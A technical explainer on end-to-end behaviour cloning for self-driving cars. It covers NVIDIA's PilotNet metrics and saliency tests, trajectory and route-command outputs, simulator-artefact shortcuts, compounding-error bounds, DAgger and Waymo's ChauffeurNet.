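Ten interventions in 600 seconds give an autonomy of 90%. The one-metre limit is generous. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane reaches the line when it is 85 centimetres off centre, so its wheels could be 15 centimetres over the line without an intervention. NVIDIA later counted a failure whenever a wheel touched the edge of the lane. Bojarski and colleagues gave no autonomy score for the simulated routes in 2016.

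"End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars" reports about 98% autonomy, meaning the share of time the car steered itself, on a typical drive from the NVIDIA office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, a few towns away. At six seconds per intervention, that would mean the driver took over about once every five minutes.

The car also drove 10 miles (16 km) without an intervention on the Garden State Parkway, a multi-lane highway. Bojarski and colleagues wrote in 2020 that early versions of PilotNet drove about 10 km between interventions on the same highway. If interventions came at random at that rate, about one 16 km run in five would have none, so this run alone can't show whether the car was better than that average.

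The 98% autonomy figure excludes lane changes and turns from one road to another, which the driver performed. The network had no training examples of these and no input indicating which way the driver wanted to go. It also didn't control the car's speed. On the first drives in the team's test car, a Lincoln MKZ, adaptive cruise control kept a set speed and slowed for the vehicle in front. The figure therefore measures how well the network could keep the car in its lane.

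Bojarski and colleagues argued in 2016 that end-to-end systems would eventually outperform pipelines, because training optimises every stage for the final task, whereas engineers choose a pipeline's intermediate goals partly because people can understand them. They did not test a pipeline on the same roads, so their results show that an end-to-end system works for lane keeping, but not that it works better than a pipeline.

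### What in the image determined the steering?

Nobody labelled lane markings or road edges for PilotNet. In 2016 its developers displayed the feature maps from the first two convolutional layers for an image of an unpaved road and found the road's outline in them. For an image of a forest with no road, the maps contained mostly noise. This showed that the network detected the road, but not that the detection affected the steering.

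Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network ... Steers a Car*, calculated which parts of an image contributed most to PilotNet's steering output. They averaged the feature maps in each convolutional layer into a single map. They enlarged the last layer's averaged map to the size of the one before it and multiplied the two point by point, so a point kept a high value only if it was strong in both. They then enlarged the product, multiplied it by the averaged map from the layer before that, and continued until they reached the size of the input image. The highest values in the final map marked what they called salient objects.

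On ordinary roads, the method highlighted lane markings and the lower parts of other cars. On a street without markings, it highlighted parked cars, and on another road, the grass at the edge. It did not highlight a crosswalk line that ran nearly horizontally across the image. It did highlight a partly hidden construction vehicle, although the authors believed no such vehicle had appeared in the training data.

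A highlighted region might still have little effect on the steering, so the authors tested this by shifting parts of the image sideways. They divided each image into the salient regions, extended by 30 pixels on every side, and the background. They then shifted the salient regions alone, the background alone, and the whole image, and took the median change in $1/r$ across 200 images for each size of shift. Moving the salient regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as moving the whole image. Moving the background had a much smaller effect.

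The result is good evidence that the highlighted regions contain most of what the network uses, but the 30-pixel margin makes it less clear how precisely they locate it. If the margin applies to the 66 by 200 image that the network receives, a single highlighted point becomes a square 61 pixels across, almost the full height of the image, and a few such points could cover most of the road. The authors chose the size of the margin by experiment, reasoning that each value in the later layers depends on a wide area of the input.

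The test also doesn't show whether a cue is reliable or merely accompanied correct steering in the training data. Pomerleau's network that steered by a ditch would have passed, since moving the ditch would have changed its steering. Grass at the edge of a road was a sensible guide for PilotNet, but ALVINN was misled when a guardrail covered a patch of grass it was using. PilotNet also stopped keeping to its lane at a trade show in Las Vegas in 2017, after the fencing and banners around the demonstration course changed.

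## Why did cloning move from steering angles to trajectories and route commands?

The 2016 version of PilotNet output one number for each camera image, the curvature to steer at that instant. By 2020 NVIDIA's network output a path for the next 100 metres, and a navigation system could choose among seven paths. A path is easier to follow accurately than a steering command, and easier to check for obstacles. Offering several paths solves a separate problem, that the same view of the road can have more than one correct path.

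### From a steering angle to a path

Bojarski and colleagues said in 2020 that they dropped the steering output partly because the same angle takes a car along different paths, depending on the car and the road. A network that ignores this can fail to keep the car in the centre of its lane. Suppose the road slopes sideways, so that a car with its wheels straight drifts along a curve with a radius of 5,000 metres. A network that follows the two-second correction rule from the previous section would settle where its correction cancels the drift, which is about 16 centimetres off centre at 20 metres per second. A controller that follows a path can compare the car's actual motion with the path and add the missing steering.

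A single steering angle also doesn't show what the car is about to do. Zero is the right output on a long straight road and also just before a sharp bend, so a safety driver who sees only the angle can't tell whether the network has detected the bend. NVIDIA's in-car monitor draws the predicted path over the camera image, so the driver can easily see whether it has.

The third difficulty was combining PilotNet with obstacle detection. If a separate system finds a stopped car 40 metres ahead, it can check whether a path runs through that spot, but it can't check a steering angle this way because the network will replace the angle a fraction of a second later. A path is also easier to combine with a map.

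Glassner, Gispan and colleagues at General Motors reached similar conclusions in *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019). They also trained a network to output a whole sequence of future steering and acceleration commands, which the simulated car carried out without a controller, but it drove worse than a network that output one command at a time. They suggest that errors accumulated because nothing corrected them, whereas a controller following a trajectory keeps correcting them. Their trajectory network drove for more than ten hours on simulated highways without a collision.

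How well a car follows a predicted path depends on its controller. In *Trajectory-guided Control Prediction for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) found that cars in the CARLA simulator could struggle in big turns when they followed a predicted path with simple controllers. Networks that output steering, throttle and brake directly tended to react late to sudden obstacles. Their network predicted both a path and direct controls, and blended them according to the situation. Using a single camera, it took first place on the public CARLA leaderboard, 13 points ahead of earlier systems that used several cameras and a lidar.

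### The 2020 network

PilotNet's path consists of 100 points one metre apart. Each point gives the distance ahead, the distance to the side and the height, measured from the car's rear axle. At 100 km/h the path covers the next 3.6 seconds. Because the points are evenly spaced in distance, they describe the shape of the path but not how fast to drive along it. The points in Glassner and colleagues' trajectories are evenly spaced in time, so wider gaps mean a higher speed.

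PilotNet is a modified ResNet, or residual network. Each layer of a plain convolutional network replaces its input with new feature maps, whereas a residual block adds its input back to the result. The block's convolutions therefore only have to learn a change to the input, which makes networks with many layers easier to train. PilotNet has four residual stages, two more convolutions and five fully connected layers. The first fully connected layer has about 2.6 million weights, ten times as many as the whole 2016 network. Training on millions of frames takes about two weeks.

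The team also changed the input image, which had been 209 pixels wide and 65 high. At that resolution, a distant off-ramp was barely visible, and the predicted path sometimes swerved just before one. The team now samples the distant road more finely than the near road, with twice the horizontal and eight times the vertical resolution at the top of the image. This took 70% more computation and increased the distance between failures in simulation by 50%. In the car, the new network drove smoothly past splits where the old one had swerved.

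### One view, two right answers

Even a sharper camera image cannot show whether the passenger wants to take an off-ramp. Suppose the road forks, and 30 metres ahead the left branch is 4 metres to the left of the car and the right branch is 4 metres to the right. Many recorded drivers approached this fork with almost identical camera images, so the network has to give nearly the same output for all of them. The table shows the average squared error, in square metres, of four possible outputs.

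| Output, 30 metres ahead | Half of drivers go left | 70% of drivers go left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 metres left | 32 | 19.2 |
| 1.6 metres left | 18.6 | 13.4 |
| Straight on | 16 | 16 |
| 4 metres right | 32 | 44.8 |

Squared error is lowest at the mean of the recorded answers. If drivers split evenly at a fork whose branches lie 4 metres to the left and right, the mean is straight ahead, into whatever separates the two roads, and its average squared error is half that of either correct answer. If 70% of the drivers go left, the mean is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.6 metres left, which is still between the branches. Absolute error is lowest at the median, which with a 70:30 split is the left branch. A network trained with absolute error would pick a real road at this fork, but it would never go right.

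The same thing happens at an obstacle that some drivers pass on the left and others on the right, where squared error favours driving into it. Glassner and colleagues had their network output several candidate trajectories, each with a probability and a spread. The loss for one recorded trajectory $y$ is

$$-\ln\sum_{k}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(y\mid\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)$$

where $\mu_k$ is candidate $k$, $\pi_k$ is its probability, $\sigma_k$ is its spread, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the height at $y$ of a bell curve centred on the candidate. The loss is low if the recorded trajectory lies close to any of the likely candidates. At the evenly split fork, the network could offer one candidate on each branch, each with a probability of one half and a spread of half a metre. These give the recorded paths a probability density 6.6 times as high as the best single bell curve, which is centred straight ahead with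 a spread of 4 metres. The car follows the candidate with the highest probability.

Many later planners also represent several possible futures, and some do so with diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. Guan and colleagues point out that a set of candidates is useful only if the planner ranks the safe ones that suit the destination above the others. The planner can't get the destination from the recordings alone. At the 70:30 fork, a car that follows the most probable candidate always goes left, even if its passenger wants to go right.

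### A route command selects the branch

In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) traced the difficulty to ordinary cloning's assumption that the observation fully explains the driver's action. At a junction, the action also depends on where the driver intends to go. They therefore had the demonstrator, while driving in CARLA, press buttons on the steering wheel to indicate one of four commands: follow the road, or turn left, go straight or turn right at the next junction. At test time, the command can come from a passenger or a route planner.

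They compared two ways of using the command. In the first, the network receives it as an extra input alongside the image and the car's speed. Nothing forces such a network to use it. In the second, the branched design, the image and speed pass through shared layers, which feed four separate sets of final layers, one for each command. The command works as a switch:

$$F(i,m,c^k)=A^k\big(J(i,m)\big)$$

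Here $i$ is the image, $m$ is the speed, $J$ is the shared part of the network, and $A^k$ is the branch for command $c^k$. Each branch outputs a steering angle and an acceleration. A recorded left turn adjusts only the shared layers and the left-turn branch, so left and right turns no longer pull a single output towards their average. Training used equal numbers of examples for each command because road-following would otherwise have dominated.

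The networks trained on two hours of human driving in one simulated town. The test had 50 journeys of at least 1 km in that town and 50 in a second town not in the training data. A journey succeeded if the car reached its destination in time.

| Network | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| No command | 20% | about 25% |
| Direction of the destination as input | 24% | 30% |
| Command as input | 78% | 52% |
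| Command selects a branch | 88% | 64% |

A network without a command had little chance of reaching a particular destination. The second row is more informative, because that network always received an accurate arrow pointing to the destination and still did hardly better. It eventually left the road to take a short cut. The branched network beat the one with the command as an extra input by five journeys out of 50 in the first town and six in the second, which could be chance. The branched network also did better on a one-fifth-scale truck, driven on a residential route with 14 junctions. It missed no turns over three runs and needed an average of 0.67 interventions per run, while the other network missed 11% of the turns and needed 2.33 interventions.

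Hawke, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*, tested route commands on a full-size car for the London company Wayve. Their network trained on about 30 hours of driving in a European city and controlled both speed and steering. On two routes outside the training data, the version with one forward camera completed 74% of left turns and 87% of right turns, with 31 attempts at each. When told to turn into narrow side roads, it tended to drive straight past them, which Hawke and colleagues attribute to the camera's limited view. Versions with side cameras mostly avoided this mistake, but their overall success rate on turns was no higher.

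Much larger networks still ignore some commands. In *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025) gave a leading planner every feasible command at each of 1,512 recorded junctions, and it ignored more than 30% of the commands. Ordinary training data includes only the command that the driver carried out at each junction. The network can therefore learn to predict the driver's path from the scene and ignore the command, with almost no increase in training error. Wu and colleagues built training examples with alternative commands for the same junction. These raised the share of commands that their own planner followed from 74% to 88%, although its score for safe and smooth driving fell from 91.4 to 88.0.

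A car can also have the right command and still fail the turn. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran six leading driving models in three simulators built from real recordings. No model passed more than 68% of the turns in any simulator, whereas the recorded human drives passed 88% to 100%. Late turn commands did not account for the failures. When the researchers corrected small errors in the car's heading inside the junction, about half of the failed turns they tested succeeded.

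### PilotNet's seven paths

PilotNet uses commands in much the same way as the branched network. During training, a control input indicating the recorded manoeuvre enters at the second fully connected layer. The version in the car has a copy of the last four layers for each manoeuvre, each with its control input fixed. It therefore produces all seven paths at once from every image, and the navigation system picks one.

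One path stays in the lane, two take the left or right branch of a split, and the other four cover the first and second halves of a lane change to the left or right. The halves are probably separate because, once the car has crossed the line, "change to the left lane" could mean settling into the lane it has just entered or moving on to the next one.

### How far PilotNet drove

NVIDIA mainly measured progress by the mean distance between failures, the average distance that PilotNet steered before a human had to take over. It rose from about 10 km for early versions to about 500 km by mid-2020 on highways, excluding places where they split or merge. PilotNet used one forward camera, with no lidar, radar or maps, and the figure is not directly comparable with most others, according to NVIDIA's *Researching and Developing an Autonomous Vehicle Lane-Following System*. The published history of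 the measure comes from the Augmented Resimulator, a simulator based on recorded drives, so part of the evidence is simulated.

The best evidence from the road is a trip from Holmdel, New Jersey, to North Carolina and back. PilotNet needed one highway intervention in about 1,300 km, some of it driven at night or in heavy rain. This is consistent with an average of 500 km between interventions, since about one such trip in four would then have at most one. But a single intervention is weak evidence, because it would also be unsurprising if the true average were 400 km or several thousand.

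PilotNet kept closer to the lane centre than people do. The team's precision score is

$$\text{precision}=100\times\frac{1\ \text{m}-\text{RMS distance from the lane centre}}{1\ \text{m}}$$

where RMS, the root mean square, is the square root of the average squared distance. PilotNet typically scored 80% in simulation, which corresponds to 20 centimetres, and human drivers score 66%, or 34 centimetres. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean better driving. The lane centre was PilotNet's training target, whereas people have no particular reason to stay on it.

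The comfort score depends on sideways jerk, the rate at which the car's sideways acceleration changes. Constant acceleration scores 100, and the score falls in proportion to the RMS jerk. Human drivers typically score around 80, and PilotNet scored about the same in simulation, but in 2020 the team had not yet measured its comfort on the road. The scale is somewhat arbitrary, and even a perfectly driven car loses points whenever it enters a curve.

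### The network that read the distortions

Until mid-2019, results in the Augmented Resimulator had tracked performance on the road. The team then added training data, adjusted the network and changed how it sampled the recordings. The distance between failures kept rising in the simulator, but the car became less stable on the road.

The first clue came from recordings of lane changes accidentally included in the simulator tests. Networks trained only to keep to their lane should have stayed in the original lane, but they followed the human driver into the next one perfectly. Something in the images revealed where the recorded car had been.

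That clue was the distortion, such as leaning poles, that the flat-ground transformation produces in the simulator's images. The distortion grows with the distance between the simulated car and the recorded one, and disappears when their positions match. The training images came from the same kind of transformation, and at that time their labels led back to the human's path. A network could therefore predict the label and follow that path by using the distortion instead of the lane markings. ALVINN had steered by the smears in its shifted images for the same reason. Camera images from a real road have no such distortion, so a network that depends on it has no signal for correcting its course when the car drifts.

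The team had unintentionally favoured such networks by keeping the changes that raised the simulator score. Some networks used artefacts even in synthetic images of a perfectly flat world, where nothing sticks up to be distorted, apparently by detecting differences between pixels that people cannot see.

Bojarski and colleagues called the effect "model affinity to perturbation artifacts", or MAPA, and designed a test for it. A person drove the same stretch of the Garden State Parkway twice, first near the left edge of a lane and then near the right edge of the same lane. The team ran the network in the simulator on each recording. A network that steers by the road should take the same position in the lane both times, while one that steers by the distortion should lean towards the side where the human drove. The score is

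$$\text{MAPA}=\frac{1}{2}\left|\frac{y_L-\bar{y}}{y_{HL}}+\frac{y_R-\bar{y}}{y_{HR}}\right|\times 100\%$$

Here $y_L$ and $y_R$ are the simulated car's average distances from the lane centre on the left-hand and right-hand recordings, and $\bar{y}$ is their average. The human's average distances are $y_{HL}$ and $y_{HR}$. Distances are positive to the left and negative to the right.

Suppose the human drove 1 metre left of centre and then 1 metre right, and the simulated car was 0.5 metres left and then 0.5 metres right. Then $\bar{y}$ is 0, each fraction is 0.5, and the score is 50%. If the car had been 0.7 metres left and then 0.3 metres right, $\bar{y}$ would be 0.2 and the score would still be 50%, because subtracting the average removes any constant offset to one side. A car that was 0.2 metres left both times would score 0%. A low score therefore shows only that a network isn't following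 the distortion, not that it drives well.

Networks trained on human paths and tuned for a high simulator score often scored above 50%. The team switched to labels that led to the lane centre, which people had marked in the recordings, and scores fell below 5%. These networks also drove very well on the road.

The new labels worked because human drivers wander around the lane centre. Suppose an image shows the road from half a metre to the left of the recorded car. With the old labels, the correction was always half a metre to the right. With the new ones, it is 0.3 metres if the driver was 0.2 metres right of centre, and 0.7 metres if the driver was 0.2 metres left. The image distortion is the same in both cases, so it no longer determines the correction. It is still a partial clue, since larger shifts need larger corrections on average. The new labels alone did not guarantee so large a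 fall in the score.

People have to mark the lane edges to produce lane-centre labels, and a few mistakes in critical places could cause unexpected failures. After tracing a jittery predicted path to wrong labels, the team began sending its most experienced labellers the stretches where the network and the label disagreed strongly. With lane-centre labels, PilotNet also no longer strictly copied its drivers. It learned to follow the centre of the lane they had chosen, but not to leave the centre when they had good reason to, such as giving a lorry more room.

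Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) met the same problem at comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance software, and describe it in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*. Their policies also trained in a simulator that transforms recorded images, and could exploit artefacts that varied with the car's offset. The researchers limited the policy to roughly 700 bits of information about each image, which leaves little room for information about the artefacts. They also trained policies in a second simulator, in which a neural network generates the images.

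## Why do small errors carry a cloned driver off course?

Recordings of good driving rarely show a car returning to its lane, so a cloned driver has few examples of how to correct a small error. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, in the worst case, the driver's total error grows with the square of the length of the drive.

### How one mistake becomes many

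Divide a drive into $T$ decisions and charge the policy a cost between 0 and 1 for each, for example 1 if the car is off course and 0 if it isn't. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of the cloned policy $\pi$, and $J(\pi^{*})$ that of the expert. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

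$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^{*})+T^{2}\varepsilon$$

A network that labels $T$ photographs with the same error rate makes only $T\varepsilon$ mistakes on average.

Until the car's first mistake, the policy has matched the expert, so the car is in a state that the expert visits and the error rate applies. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the error rate at decision $t$, the chance that the first mistake happens there is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that mistake, the car may be in a state that the recordings never covered, where $\varepsilon$ gives no information, so the proof assumes a cost of 1 for every remaining decision, of which there are at most $T$. The expected total cost is therefore at most $T(\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_T)$, which equals $T^2\varepsilon$ because $\varepsilon$ is the average of the $\varepsilon_t$.

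Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the cost does grow this fast. For example, one minute of driving at ten decisions a second gives $T = 600$. A policy with an average error rate $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 could make all its mistakes at the first decision, where it would be wrong 60% of the time (0.6/600 = 0.001). If the car can't recover, 60% of drives are off course for all 600 decisions. The average across all drives is then 360 decisions off course, which is exactly $T^2\varepsilon$.

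Most policies spread their mistakes out. If the chance of a mistake is 0.001 at every decision and the car never recovers, it is still on course after $t$ decisions with probability $0.999^t$. The expected number of decisions off course is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{600}\left(1-0.999^{t}\right)\approx 149$$

If the car gets back on course within ten decisions, or one second, the expected 0.6 mistakes put it off course for about 6 decisions in total. On a two-minute drive, a car that never recovers spends about 502 decisions off course, while one that recovers spends about 12. Yet all these policies differ from the driver in one recorded decision out of a thousand, so an open-loop test would give them the same score.

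Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, suggests thinking of $T$ as the time over which one mistake can keep causing others, rather than the length of the drive. If a car returns to its lane within a second of a mistake, $T$ is small even on a drive of several hours.

### Letting the policy drive and the expert correct it

Ross and colleagues proved a second bound that includes the ability to recover:

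$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^{*})+uT\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the policy's error rate in the states it visits itself, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof replaces the expert's decisions with the policy's one at a time, in order. Each of the $T$ replacements adds at most $u$ if the policy gets that decision wrong.

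If an expert can always get the car back on course within ten decisions, $u$ is 10 and the bound for the one-minute drive is 6. If a single wrong action can put the car in front of a lorry, and no expert can undo it, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is 360 again.

To use this bound, engineers need a policy with a low error rate in the states it reaches by its own driving. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, trains one as follows:

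1. The expert drives, and a policy trains on the recording.
2. The policy drives, and a program records the states it reaches.
3. The expert gives the action that he or she would have taken in each of those states.
4. A new policy trains on these examples together with all the earlier ones.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineers keep the policy that performs best on validation data.

Ross and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of no more than $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the average error of the best single policy on the states from all $N$ rounds. This error may be higher than that of plain cloning, because the data now include awkward positions as well as good driving. The proof assumes unlimited driving in each round and a loss that is strongly convex, which roughly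 means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Linear models can satisfy the convexity condition, but neural networks generally don't. Bagnell writes that the method works remarkably well even without convexity.

With $u$ at 10 and $T$ at 600, the guarantee would require thousands of rounds, but the experiments needed far fewer. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. The kart moved at a fixed speed, and a linear formula set its steering five times a second from the colours in a 25 by 19 pixel image. A human player supplied the correct steering, and each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 examples.

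Bagnell reports that the plainly cloned policy fell off the track three or four times a lap and did not improve with more recorded laps, because the player's laps were all much alike. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15, or about 15,000 examples. Both policies used the same linear formula, so the difference came from the examples. Bagnell also rules out overfitting, since the cloned policy's error on recordings it had not trained on was close to its training error. A single track without traffic is very different from a public road, but the test isolates the effect of how the data was collected.

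In an experiment with Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned player often ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there, because the recordings had no examples of that position. The player trained with DAgger also got stuck there in the early rounds, but the expert supplied the right action and the player learned to get free. Such gaps in data coverage are among the causes that *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, advises engineers to look for before blaming supervised learning itself.

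### Why people are poor at labelling a drifting car

In step 3 of DAgger, as Bagnell describes it, a program records the expert's correction but the car does not carry it out. On a real car, the expert would be turning a steering wheel that has no effect. People normally steer by turning the wheel a little, watching what happens and adjusting. If the car drifts right and turning the wheel two degrees left changes nothing, the expert tends to turn it further, so the recorded label exaggerates the correction. Labelling from video afterwards avoids this, but the person then has to guess a steering angle for every frame. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) identifies manual labelling as the limit on DAgger's scale.

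DAgger also puts a half-trained policy in control of a moving car. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) deals with this by collecting data only from networks that have passed a mathematical check that the car will settle back onto its path. The experiments used a small-scale car on an indoor track, and the expert was a program that can calculate a correction for any position. In a variant called HG-DAgger, a person takes over when the car gets into trouble, and the method keeps only the person's steering from those stretches, when it was actually moving the car.

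Noise injection collects recovery examples without letting the policy drive. In DART, a method from 2017, a program adds random disturbances to the expert's commands while the expert drives. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* explains that this adds recovery states to the data. The label is the expert's own command, without the disturbance. Because the driver never swerves on purpose, the method avoids one of Pomerleau's objections, that learning has to be switched off during the swerves. Disturbing the steering in traffic is still dangerous, and the disturbances must be large enough to cover the policy's own mistakes.

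Augmentation, as in ALVINN and PilotNet, avoids both the danger and the confused driver. *Rectify, Don't Regret* applies a related idea to a network that predicts trajectories. In training, the network drifts under its own predictions, and its target is the path the recorded vehicle took.

All these methods are weakest just before a crash, when there may be no good correction to record. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) examines SimLingo, a camera-based driving model trained on a fixed set of expert recordings. In closed-loop tests, collisions accounted for about 80% of its failed routes. Its times to collision (the time before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course) were also much shorter than those in its training data. The expert had avoided close calls, so the model had few examples of how to get out of one.

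### ChauffeurNet

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) of the self-driving company Waymo tested how far plain cloning could go with a large amount of data. They trained on about 26 million examples (rounded to 30 million in the paper) from 60 days of continuous driving, leaving out highways and long periods when the car was stationary.

ChauffeurNet is a planner trained by behaviour cloning. A separate perception system finds vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, and a program draws them on an overhead map of the surrounding 80 by 80 metres. The map also shows the lanes, speed limits, intended route and the car's own positions over the last eight seconds. From this map, the network predicts a two-second trajectory of ten points, 0.2 seconds apart, which a controller follows.

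The network could use the car's recorded past positions as a short cut. A driver who is about to stop at a stop sign is already slowing down, so the network could learn to continue the slowing and ignore the sign. When it drove for itself, it would then never start to slow down. The team hid the past positions in half of the training examples for every version of the network, including the one that served as plain imitation.

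Plain imitation still failed on a narrow street with a parked vehicle, where the network got stuck behind the vehicle or hit it, although there was room to pass. The team added altered trajectories and extra losses.

To alter a trajectory, a program kept the start and end points, moved the car's present position by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve through the three points. The network then had to predict the path back from the displaced position. The program discarded curves that were too sharp to drive, and gave each altered example a tenth of the weight of a real one so that the network would not learn to wander. Because the input was a drawn map, the program could redraw it for the new position without the distortions in PilotNet's transformed photographs.

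Some altered trajectories ran into other vehicles or off the road, and the team kept these on purpose for the sake of the extra losses. The collision loss for the $k$-th predicted point is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collision}}=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y}B_k(x,y)\,O_k(x,y)$$

The map is $W$ by $H$ pixels, here 400 by 400, and each pixel is 20 centimetres across. $B_k(x,y)$ is the network's estimate of the probability that the car will cover the pixel at $(x,y)$, and $O_k(x,y)$ is 1 if another road user is there and 0 otherwise. If the network assigns probability 1 to a position that overlaps a parked car by 40 centimetres along a length of 4 metres, the overlap is 40 pixels and the loss is 40/160,000, or 0.00025. If the path clears the parked car, the loss is zero. Imitation loss, by contrast, is the same for a path 40 centimetres too far to the right whether a parked car or empty road is there.

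Similar losses penalise leaving the road and straying from the shape of the target path. Two other losses train the network to predict where other road users will go and which parts of the map are road.

The altered trajectories and the collision loss depend on each other. Real recordings contain no collisions, so once the network roughly reproduces the recorded paths, the collision loss is close to zero and has no further effect on training. An altered example can supply a collision, but its target path may run through the parked car. The imitation loss then pulls the network into the car while the collision loss pushes it away. The team therefore switched off the imitation losses for a random half of the examples, a method they call imitation dropout.

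To find out what each addition contributed, they trained five versions and tested each in a simulator. All five handled stop signs, red lights and lane following well. Their results differed on the harder tests, which had 20 runs of each kind.

| Training | Starting off centre before a bend | Passing a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Never recovered | Hit it about half the time, sometimes got stuck behind it |
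| Altered trajectories added | Recovered in the half with lower starting speeds | Hit it about half the time |
| Extra losses added as well | Recovered in the half with lower starting speeds | Hit it about half the time |
| The same, with imitation at half weight | Always recovered | Hit it about half the time |
| The same, with imitation dropout | Always recovered | Hit it in 10% of runs |

The off-centre starts directly test compounding error. After training on 60 days' worth of good driving, the network that only imitated never returned to its lane, while adding altered examples alone brought it back in half of the runs. The parked-car test also required the extra losses together with imitation dropout. So compounding error probably wasn't the whole problem there, and the loss also had to treat a collision as worse than an ordinary deviation of the same size.

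The samples are small, and 10% of 20 runs is two runs. Bansal and colleagues note that in some runs the car started so fast that it may not have had time to steer round. Behind a slow car, the version with imitation dropout did worse than the one with imitation at half weight at the largest speed differences, because it tried too aggressively to pass and grazed the left edge of the road.

In open-loop tests on 10,000 recorded examples, the network that only imitated had a smaller average distance error than the one with imitation dropout, although it drove much worse. Bansal and colleagues also put the dropout version in a real Waymo car in place of the usual planner. It stopped at stop signs, made turns and drove for long periods without leaving its trajectory, but the paper gives no distance or intervention rate. They wrote that it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planners.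 It could not make U-turns, and its view of 64 metres ahead and 40 metres to each side was too limited for some merges. They expected highly interactive situations to need exploration in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning.

### When a longer drive costs nothing extra

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound takes the error rate as given. In practice it depends on the amount of data, and longer drives supply more data. Foster and colleagues used this in 2024 to show that plain cloning can do much better than the older bound suggests. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, set out the result. The policy gives a probability for every possible action, and training minimises the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. If the expert always acts in the same way in the same state, the extra cost is at most of the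 order of

$$T\,\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded drives and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from.

The fraction is roughly the chance that the policy departs from the expert at some point in a drive, whatever the drive's length. With 10,000 one-minute drives and a million candidate policies, it is 13.8/10,000, or about 0.0014. Even if every departure ruined the whole minute, the policy would average less than one extra bad decision per drive of 600 decisions, ignoring constant factors. This is consistent with the older bound, because ten times as many decisions per drive give about ten times as much to learn from, so $\varepsilon$ falls in proportion to $1/T$ and cancels one factor of $T$. If the expert's choices vary, as people's do, the bound uses the square root of the fraction, and the same data give a bound of about 22 bad decisions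 per drive.

The result requires the expert's policy to be among the candidate policies. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that this is often impossible in practice. The assumption is doubtful for driving, since a network with one forward camera lacks what the driver saw in the mirrors or remembered from the last junction. More data does not remove errors caused by this missing information.

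It also requires the policy to reproduce the expert's actions exactly with high probability. This is reasonable for choosing a word or a button but not for a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can come very close to a continuous function and still be wrong at practically every point if only an exact match counts. A policy that steers 2.01 degrees where the driver steered 2.00 has an error rate of 1 by this standard, so $T^2\varepsilon$ is 360,000 for a drive of 600 decisions.

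### Exponential growth with continuous steering

Simchowitz and colleagues later proved that errors can grow exponentially when actions are continuous, even in a setting that looks easy. The expert's actions are a smooth function of the state, nothing happens at random, and disturbances die out both with no control and under the expert's control. The learner has the recordings but does not know how the system responds to its actions. If the learned policy is also smooth, and is either deterministic or adds the same random noise in every state, its worst-case closed-loop error is at least of the order of $1.05^T$ times its error on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. For $T = 100$ decisions, $1.05^T$ is about 131.

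In a simplified version of their argument, $x$ is the distance from where the expert would be. At each step the system turns $x$ into either $1.05x$ or $-1.05x$ and then adds the policy's correction. The learner can't tell which system it faces, because the expert was always at zero. Near zero, a smooth policy's correction is approximately $kx$ for some number $k$. With $k=-1$, the error shrinks to a twentieth at each step in one system and more than doubles in the other. Whatever the value of $k$, the error grows by at least 5% per step in one of the two systems. The full proof uses pairs of systems that would settle down without any correction, but a policy that copies the expert closely must destabilise one of the two.

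If disturbances can grow by themselves, the factor becomes $2^T$, and no method that learns only from recordings avoids it. These limits also apply to inverse reinforcement learning if it learns only from the recordings and has no information about how the system responds.

Cars meet only some of these assumptions. Steering is continuous, and a network such as the 2016 PilotNet, which gives a single output for each image, is close to the kind of smooth policy in the theorem. The recordings also contain little data on how the car behaves away from the lane centre. But engineers know quite accurately how a car responds to its steering wheel, and Simchowitz and colleagues stress that their result depends on not knowing this. A controller that follows a predicted trajectory uses that knowledge. A car that points slightly off course also drifts sideways at a constant rate rather than exponentially.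 The theorem concerns the worst problem of its type, and keeping to a motorway lane is probably easier.

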